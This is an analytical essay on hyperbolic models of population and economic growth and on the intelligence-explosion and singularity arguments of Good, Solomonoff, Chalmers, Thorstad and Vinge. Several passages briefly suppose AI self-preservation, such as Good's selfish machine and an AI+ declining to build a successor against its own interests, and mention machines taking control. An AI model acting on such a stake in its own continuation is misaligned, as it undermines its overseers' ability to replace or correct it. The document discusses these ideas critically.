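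Kremer did not expect population to become infinite, because in his fuller model its growth eventually slows as people get richer, even without famine or overcrowding. Having children takes time, so when technology advances fast enough, population can't keep up and income per person starts to rise. Higher income at first leads to more surviving children, but above some level it leads to fewer, because parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising children and spend more on educating each child.

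What happens to technology after that depends on whether inventions get harder to make. In a more general version that Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, technology grows according to

dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ

where ψ and φ set how strongly people and existing technology contribute. If φ is 1, a constant population can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Kremer's illustrative calculation gives φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. On those values, technology grows by 2% a year while population grows by 1%, but its growth fades away if population stops growing. The same values still produce hyperbolic growth for as long as Malthus's rule holds. An economy can therefore be on course for infinity for thousands of years and then lose its acceleration without any change in how people do research.

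### A test on separated continents

World population has only one history, and many other things rose along with it, so Kremer looked for cases in which population differed and little else did. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four regions began with similar technology and population density, the one with the most land had the most people and should have progressed fastest.

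In 1500, the regions with more land had more advanced technology, as he predicted. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities, and then mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians came next. They lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

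Kremer also calculated how dense each population should have been, after choosing the model's constant to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model does well on the two smallest regions, where it predicts almost no growth, but its prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The constant that matches the Old World is also about six times larger than the one from the world population series. Kremer suggests that some of this discrepancy may come from errors in the early population figures. A large continent has both more inventors and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the test supports the claim that size helped but can't separate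 these two advantages.

### Later dates, and a rival without one

After population growth slowed, the date at which the fitted curves became infinite began to change. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted hyperbolic curves to population up to 1998 and got 2078. They did the same for share prices, including a Dow Jones index that other researchers had extended back to 1790, and got 2068. But curves that became infinite in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration in population, so the data barely constrained the date. To narrow it down, they added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, and got 2052, give or take ten years. The new formula cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but it has seven adjustable numbers and they had few population figures to fit it to. When they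 dropped the figures after 1970, the result no longer agreed with the others.

Their stock-market curve is easier to check. It put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to rise to two and a half times that level in about two years.

Johansen and Sornette's more lasting contribution may be theoretical. Suppose that population is constant and that technology A grows at a speed proportional to A^θ K^β, where K is capital. With θ = 0.7 and constant capital, technology never becomes infinite in finite time. But better technology also raises output, and people invest some of that output as new capital. Johansen and Sornette show that technology and capital together do become infinite in finite time if θ + β is greater than 1, even when neither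 would alone. With θ = 0.7, β = 0.5 is enough.

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, thought the hyperbola was the wrong shape. He used estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. In his preferred model, growth has been exponential within each of three periods, and each new period began when a faster way of growing took over:

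- Hunting: world product doubled about every 224,000 years.
- Farming: it doubled about every 909 years, from about 4900 BC.
- Industry: it doubles every 6.3 years once the change from farming is complete.

This model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. The model also overestimates recent growth. Hanson put the midpoint of the change from farming to industry at 2020, and his formula implies that by then world product should double every 12 or 13 years. According to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

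Hanson then calculated that another jump of the same size would produce an economy that doubles in about two weeks. In the version from later in 2000, he gave the doubling time in days and said there was only weak evidence for such a jump within the next century. His caution is justified because two or three past transitions are a very small sample. No finite number of jumps would make the economy infinite, but an endless series would if each period had about as many doublings as the last and those doublings were a hundred times faster. Hanson considered such a series unreasonable to expect.

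David Roodman returned to the hyperbola in 2020, in the technical paper behind his essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Earlier authors had fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. In Roodman's model random shocks strike at every moment and affect everything that follows, so an epidemic might delay the wheel by a thousand years. Leaving out some technicalities, the growth rate of world product y is

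s y^B + δ + random shocks

where δ covers steady losses or gains. Any B above 0 gives the accelerating growth that can become infinite. Using data back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Randomness could in principle have made the explosion avoidable. Instead, the model gives a median date of 2047 and puts the chance that no explosion ever happens at about 1 in 10^69.

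That number applies only if the model is right, and recent growth is a reason to doubt the model. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047, world product would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and would be growing by nearly 9% now. It actually grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Standard growth models reproduce this steadiness only when economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output feeds back into every input, growth generally speeds up or dies away. The two steady centuries might therefore be a pause in a much longer acceleration, although they are also the centuries with by far the best data.

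| Account | Quantity | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population | 2026 |
| Hanson, hyperbola he rejected | World product | 2004 |
| Hanson, growth modes | World product | Never, with finitely many modes |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic indices | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Roodman | World product | 2047 (median) |

### How good are the ancient data?

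Kremer's three estimates for the years before 10,000 BC all come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. For most later dates he used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures before 200 BC depend on archaeology and anthropology. The two sources can differ greatly. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people and Deevey gives 86.5 million. Kremer lists four sets of estimates for the first years AD, ranging from 133 million to about 300 million.

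Agreement between series can also mislead, because their authors borrowed from one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Hanson used Bradford De Long's estimates of world product, as did Johansen and Sornette. De Long took his early population figures from Kremer and calculated incomes from a linear relation between income and population growth that, as Hanson (2000) explains, held between about 1850 and 1950. In a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, De Long warned that rough agreement between estimates does not make them correct. Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with estimates based partly on genetic evidence.

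None of this casts doubt on acceleration itself. At 1% growth a year, two people would become 8.3 billion in about 2,200 years, so growth must have been far slower for most of human history. Kremer could also reply that random errors make a relation between population and growth harder to find, and that he found one in every set of estimates he tried.

On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.064% a year between 3000 and 1000 BC, and by 0.083% a year between 1000 BC and AD 1000. Several times as many people were alive in the later period, so his model predicts a growth rate several times higher, but the rate rose by less than a third. Hanson's constant rate for farming, 0.076% a year, fits these four thousand years better than Kremer's hyperbola. Much of the support for the hyperbola comes from the acceleration after 1500, and a single acceleration could equally be a change from one exponential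 to another.

### What an infinite value can mean

The population can't become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before the date. The engineers' equation requires the whole world's population to be growing by 4% a year by 2002, and births have rarely made even a single country's population grow much faster than that. The equation was therefore bound to fail by about then, at least 24 years before doomsday, whatever happened to family size.

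Johansen and Sornette compare growth that becomes infinite at a date with a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rattles faster and faster, and in the ideal equations the rate becomes infinite at a definite moment. In reality, air and friction stop the coin. The infinity is fictitious, but the motion still cannot continue past that moment. By analogy, they take 2052 to be the approximate centre of a transition from accelerating growth to something else, which might be decline, a stable population that lives within the earth's means, or expansion into space. They date the peak of population growth to 1970 and treat the slowdown since then as the start of the transition.

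Little could count against this reading, since it takes faster growth as a sign that the world is approaching the singularity and slower growth as a sign that the world has begun to pass through it. Roodman's own interpretation is similarly broad. He thinks output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence, or collapse because people exhaust some essential resource. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

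The date also expresses how long the present growth rate could keep rising in proportion to size before it became absurd, so it is less of a prediction than it looks. On a hyperbola with e = 1, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. At 2% a year infinity is 50 years away, and at today's 0.85% it is almost 120 years away, around 2144, so the date moves later when growth slows.

### What the curves add to acceleration

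By the rule in the first section, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot added a good deal, because their equation gave a population figure to check for every year before the population became infinite. Kremer added a cause, a test that did not depend on the world's single history, and a reason for the acceleration to end. Hanson showed that growth that never becomes infinite can fit much the same past. Johansen and Sornette showed that technology and capital can become infinite together, but they read the date more loosely, which made their prediction somewhat harder to check than von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's. Roodman added a better treatment of chance, though growth in this century has so far been well below his curve.

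## The intelligence explosion

Kremer's loop between people and technology needs a growing population. I. J. Good described a loop in which machines design better machines, so progress could drive further progress even if the population did not grow.

### Butler, Turing and von Neumann

The fear that machines will overtake people is a century older than Good's paper. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that over the ages people would become the inferior race. But in Butler's account people make all the improvements, so nothing causes the process to run away.

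Alan Turing expected a faster change. In a 1951 lecture he said that once machines started to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was thinking of machines that learn, not machines that design their successors.

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, lukeprog (2012) points out that John von Neumann came closer. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann said that automata below a critical size can only build others simpler than themselves, while each automaton above that size can build others that are more complex and more capable, in a process that "can become explosive". He was describing what automata can build, and he did not use the idea in his 1955 essay on accelerating technology.

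### Good's inference

Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the idea at least three times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He added that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

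In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might get that far. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any earlier development in any science, and he guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He considered two obstacles. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. A selfish machine might also not want to design its own replacement, but people could then let it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

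The famous version came from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His inference has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
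3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spells out what happens between steps 3 and 4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, being a better designer than people, can design a better one, and its successor can do the same. This reasoning leads to a series of improving machines, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes, so Good's "unquestionably" is stronger than the first three steps justify. Good also compared the machine with a single person, but a whole profession would have built it, and one machine that is cleverer than any engineer may still achieve less than ten thousand engineers.

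Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Walsh both quote the passage but stop just before this proviso. The proviso limits the claim about the last invention but not the explosion, since an uncontrolled machine could still design a better one. The condition is also strange, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they had control. Good nevertheless opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His expectation that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuits has proved more accurate than his view that someone would probably build it in the twentieth century.

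### An explosion without acceleration

Good's inference includes no premise about how fast technology progressed beforehand. In 1962 he did expect work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially for about eight years, but that was a reason to expect the first machine soon, not to think it would set off an explosion.

Good's loop could follow Sandberg's "linear takeover". If machines gain one point of design skill a year, starting from zero, while people stay at 200, a machine overtakes its designers in year 201. If each machine then takes a month to design a successor that is 10% better, skill doubles about every seven months. Even a perfect record of the first 200 years would show only linear growth.

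Change could just as well accelerate without an intelligence explosion. Chips, for example, could double in speed every two years for as long as physics allowed, with people doing all the design. The long records of population and output that Kremer and Roodman used are therefore weak evidence about Good's claim. Better evidence would show how far a more capable designer can improve on its own design.

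### The arithmetic of faster researchers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the American researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an equation for the explosion, which Good had not done. He compared machines with the whole community of computer scientists instead of one clever person. He assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the cost therefore halves every two years.

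Let c be the size of the research community, with c = 1 at the start, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. Then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

with A = ln 2/4, or about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when c stays at 1. According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a higher percentage rate. Together they give

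dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square of c makes the growth hyperbolic, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. The exact solutions are about a tenth of a year shorter.

In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later, around 2036. This estimate covers only the hardware. The programs depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He also didn't believe in the infinity, since infinities in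 science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought it very likely that the community's capacity could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for what he calls a speed explosion, and quotes a shorter version that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own working time. If the researchers are programs that run on the latest hardware, they get through two years of work in one year after the first doubling, in six months after the second, and so on. The total time in years is

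2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

After ten doublings the researchers run 1,024 times faster than at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. At each doubling the speed equals 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years since the start. This is practically the same curve as von Foerster's, with machine speed in place of population.

Thinking faster does not necessarily make a researcher better. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers agrees that there could be a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, or the other way round.

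### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
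4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops people or machines from using their abilities. Neither accelerating change nor infinity appears in the argument.

In support of premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He accepts that nobody can rule out the objection that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck, but in 2010 he still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The most relevant critics hardly dispute the premise. In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman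 AI within 30 or 40 years, and the philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence.

Premise 2 depends on how people create the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, and brain simulation may not be either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Chalmers replies that simulated researchers on fast hardware would help find an extendible method. He expects machine learning to be one.

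Walsh objects that learning to do a task is different from improving the way one learns. People pick up new skills much more easily than they become better learners, and learning algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that further adjustment cannot improve. He noted in 2016 that deep learning, which uses many-layered artificial neural networks, had improved because of larger networks, more data and hard work by human researchers, not because the algorithms had improved themselves. AI systems have since taken on some of the researchers' work, though how much they speed it up is a separate question. The objection weakens premise 2 less than Walsh suggests, because people could make the improvement from AI to AI+ themselves, but it matters more for premise 3.

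### Do the gains keep up?

Chalmers supports premise 3 with an argument by induction. An AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, so it can create something more intelligent than itself, and so can each of its successors. The gains must not shrink too fast, however. Chalmers therefore assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks an opponent's best chance is to deny this. The table shows how much depends on it, for machines that start with an intelligence of 1:

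| Gain in each generation | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | 13,800 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The bottom row is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, in which intelligence levels off at 21% above the starting point. In the middle row, each generation's gain is 10% divided by its number in the sequence. Intelligence then has no ceiling, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion, taking about 620 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to rise a hundredfold.

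Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each 10% more intelligent and twice as fast as the last, so that infinitely many generations fit into four years. Intelligence would rise a hundredfold in 49 generations, and the 49th would take about a fifth of a microsecond, in which light travels less than 70 metres. Chalmers accepts that infinitely many generations in four years are physically impossible, but the calculation also shows that speed would reach a physical limit well before intelligence had risen a hundredfold. The remaining generations would then follow at a more or less steady pace.

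Chalmers thinks gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. His evidence is that Turing was, in his view, only slightly more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad has two good replies. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability are different. Chalmers can restate his argument in terms of design ability, but then it is hard to maintain that Turing was only slightly better than average.

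Thorstad also gives evidence that research gets harder. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this last figure to criticize the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) divides design effort by the difficulty of making a further gain to find how fast machine intelligence rises. Bostrom supposed that a constant effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months. If so, gains get easier as capacity rises, and growth becomes hyperbolic once the machines supply the effort themselves. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. But the real effort was not constant, and Solomonoff's equations contain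 the same mistake, since they assume that a research community of fixed size would keep halving the cost of computing every four years.

The mistake is less damaging than it looks. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014. If the researchers had been machines whose output rose in step with their chips, their capacity would have grown three millionfold while the difficulty of the research rose eighteenfold, and progress would have accelerated enormously. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, allow for research becoming harder. It therefore matters less whether research gets harder than whether its difficulty grows faster than the researchers' abilities.

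A better objection is that research output might not keep pace with improvements in chips. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which performance rose at most linearly while computing power rose exponentially. He challenges defenders of an explosion to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially. Ord's measure for chess, the odds of beating a fixed opponent, would meet that challenge, but winning at chess is very different from designing computers.

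Solomonoff's model partly avoids this objection, because it multiplies the number of researchers without requiring each one to become cleverer. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that a machine n times larger would do much more than n times the research, because its parts could share ideas far better than separate scientists can. He offered no measurements, and Good had worried in 1962 that a very large brain might be impossible to organise.

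Bottlenecks rule out a finite-time singularity more reliably than diminishing returns do. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can never run more than ten times faster. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and a tenth of that time goes on building factories, which takes just as long in every later doubling however fast the researchers think. Successive doublings then take 2 years, 1.1, 0.65 and so on, but never less than 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Like Ord's minimum time for each generation, this limit prevents a finite-time singularity. But the researchers still become a thousand times faster in 5.6 years instead of 4, so Thorstad's summary, that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, is too strong for a case like this.

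Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he considers such growth often too slow. But Chalmers asks only for AI++ within decades of AI+, so twenty years would be fast enough for him. Thorstad's evidence is strong against Bostrom's 18 months but much weaker against Chalmers's decades, although Chalmers has little positive evidence that the gains would continue.

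Even if an intelligence explosion happened, it might improve only some abilities. Chalmers shows that his argument works for any ability that improves itself, such as programming, without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. He leaves open whether machines that became vastly better programmers would also become better at medicine or diplomacy. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is motivation. People might ban the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its interests, like Good's selfish machine. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

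### What Good added to Adams and Ulam

Adams also had a loop, but he had no independent way to measure the attraction that drove it. In Good's loop, people can examine how capable a machine is separately from how capable a machine it can design. Good's loop counts as new content under the rule in the first section because it is a cause that Adams lacked and that Ulam's sentence does not mention. It also avoids Price's ceiling, which depended on the supply of human scientists. Von Neumann had the central idea in 1949, but Good applied it to the whole of science and to the future of the human race.

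Good offered no measurement that could prove him wrong about the loop. The dates he gave for the first machine's arrival, 1978 and later the end of the century, have passed, but they don't test his claim about what it would do afterwards. Solomonoff tied the loop to two measurable quantities, the cost of computing and the number of researchers. Chalmers identified the assumption to test, which is that more capable machines will be significantly better at designing machines. If they turn out to be hardly any better, there will be no intelligence explosion, however fast technology has been advancing.

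## Vinge's limit on prediction

I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge concluded that people would then be unable to foresee what came next, which is the event horizon claim.

### The column, the essay and the dates

Vinge recalled in 2001 that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He gave no year, but he evidently expected the transition within a century, because he added that an author who set a story further ahead than that needed a nuclear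 war in between to keep the world intelligible.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. People build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
3. People and computers become so closely linked that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

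The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years mainly because hardware was steadily improving. A friend had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

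The thirty years ended in March 2023, and the range has about four years left. As of October 2026, machines outperform the best people at a growing number of intellectual tasks, but researchers still dispute whether any machine matches human intelligence in general, and the human era has not ended. The prediction in the essay's abstract is harder to judge, because Vinge promised only the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and means that nobody has yet used are difficult to recognise. He allowed more time in Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, where he said that if his ideas were true the singularity would happen within fifty years, or by 2045.

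Vinge was less successful at predicting the route to superhuman intelligence. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier path than pure AI, and that the internet might produce it first, but the most striking gains so far have come from AI. He was more successful in 1998, when he suggested that a singularity was likely if engineers began to build their largest systems by unpredictable, biological methods, and that within ten or fifteen years biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Artificial neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, fit that description well, and they came to dominate much of AI research after 2012.

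### Unknowable, or only harder to know

Vinge told Wired that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this is the strong form of the event horizon claim, that people can predict nothing about the world after minds greater than human exist. The weak form is that people lose the ability to predict some things they could otherwise have predicted. If the weak form were only that people can't predict some things, it would be trivial, because that is also true of next year.

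The black hole is a better illustration of the weak form. Nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens inside, but astronomers can use its mass to predict how nearby stars will orbit it. In 1998 Vinge explained that he had liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and needing a more complicated model is a much smaller problem than facing an unknowable future.

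By then Vinge had reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild version very credible, but said his intuition still favoured the strong one.

### The chess player's forecast

Vinge supported the claim mostly with analogies. The argument behind them seems to be this:

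1. Once minds greater than human exist, their choices largely determine what happens.
2. Predicting a mind's particular choices requires matching its ability.
3. People cannot match the ability of a mind greater than their own.
4. People therefore cannot predict its particular choices.
5. People therefore cannot predict what happens.

Chess supports the argument as far as step 4. If a player could always foresee a stronger opponent's moves, she could play those moves herself, and the opponent would not be stronger. She may guess an obvious recapture, but she cannot foresee the moves that make her opponent stronger.

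She can still foresee the result. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91 and 800 points gives 0.99. The weaker player gets no better at predicting moves as the gap widens, but she becomes almost certain of the outcome. Step 5 therefore does not follow from step 4.

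Her forecast depends on knowing that the opponent wants to win. The ratings are a poor guide when the opponent is a parent who sometimes lets a child win. They also help little in predicting the winner when two players are equally strong. Predicting a world with superhuman minds therefore requires knowing what those minds want and whether any of them can overpower the rest. Even then, many details are hard to predict. A person might correctly predict that a machine will cure a disease without foreseeing how, or what else the cure will do.

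This may explain why science fiction writers were, as Vinge put it, perhaps the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". A novelist has to invent particular decisions and conversations, which are like the moves in a chess game, while a government deciding whether to allow a machine mostly needs to know the result.

Step 2 also needs a qualification for machines that differ from people only in speed. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman". A person could in principle follow its reasoning, but not in time. If it thought a million times faster than a person, a person would need more than 2,700 years to work through one day of its thinking. "Strong superhumanity", which he thought the better guide to the future, would differ from human intelligence in kind.

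Step 3 holds only for people who stay as they are, but two of Vinge's four routes enhance people directly. In a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon instead of a singularity. He still preferred "singularity", because the change might be as great as an embryo becoming a child, and it is doubtful whether the embryo has simply moved on to better things.

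### Adams's ape and Popper's proof

The ape in Henry Adams's 1909 essay could neither have foreseen a mathematician nor wished for one. Because it could not have wished for the change, it could not have judged whether the change was for the better. Vinge reached a similar conclusion at the end of his 1993 essay. He expected minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thought ideas of good and evil formed among separate, unchanging minds would not fit them.

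The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. His argument does not assume minds greater than human ones. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. A physicist who forecast the full theory of relativity in 1900, for example, would have discovered it then.

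The central step in Popper's argument is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. He thought he could prove this, because a predictor gets those results only by working them out, and he applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors. He still accepted some social forecasting, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

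Popper's limit applied in 1600 as much as it does now. It would also apply to a superintelligence, which could not predict its own discoveries. But the limit concerns a society's knowledge of itself, so Popper's proof does not rule out a sufficiently powerful outsider predicting everything that people will discover. Vinge's argument is about a weaker mind's knowledge of a stronger one.

Popper's argument also suggests that accelerating change would shorten the period over which people can usefully forecast, even without greater-than-human minds. If discoveries came ten times faster, a forecast for next year would have to allow for as many surprises as a ten-year forecast does now. Vinge's claim adds to this only if the arrival of greater-than-human minds would make prediction harder still.

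### The exchange of 1998

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's claim, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. A book version appeared as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013). Vinge noticed that earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, while Hanson's commentators were more likely to doubt that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

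Hanson thought the comparison with animals was misleading. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think in abstractions at all, not because it is a certain number of steps below them. People have language and general concepts, including sciences of the mind, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction suddenly fails. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no larger than a human's but supported by vast unconscious resources, so that it resembled a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind is easier to imagine, but that might not help anyone predict its choices.

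Even the animal comparison allows some prediction. Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, pointed out that butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and that lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside humans. Insects manage with a crude model of the few things about people that matter to them, and people might manage as well with superhuman minds. The comparison is not especially reassuring, though, because people also kill insects in ways that no insect could anticipate.

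The physicist Michael Nielsen distinguished an unpredictable future from an uncertain one. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably think it very likely. In a truly unpredictable future, they would have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. Nielsen thought the idea of such a future absurd, because some limits hold for any machine, however intelligent. Signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light. Physicists showed in 1982, using only equations known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. But Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics, economies and societies, which are what most people want to know about.

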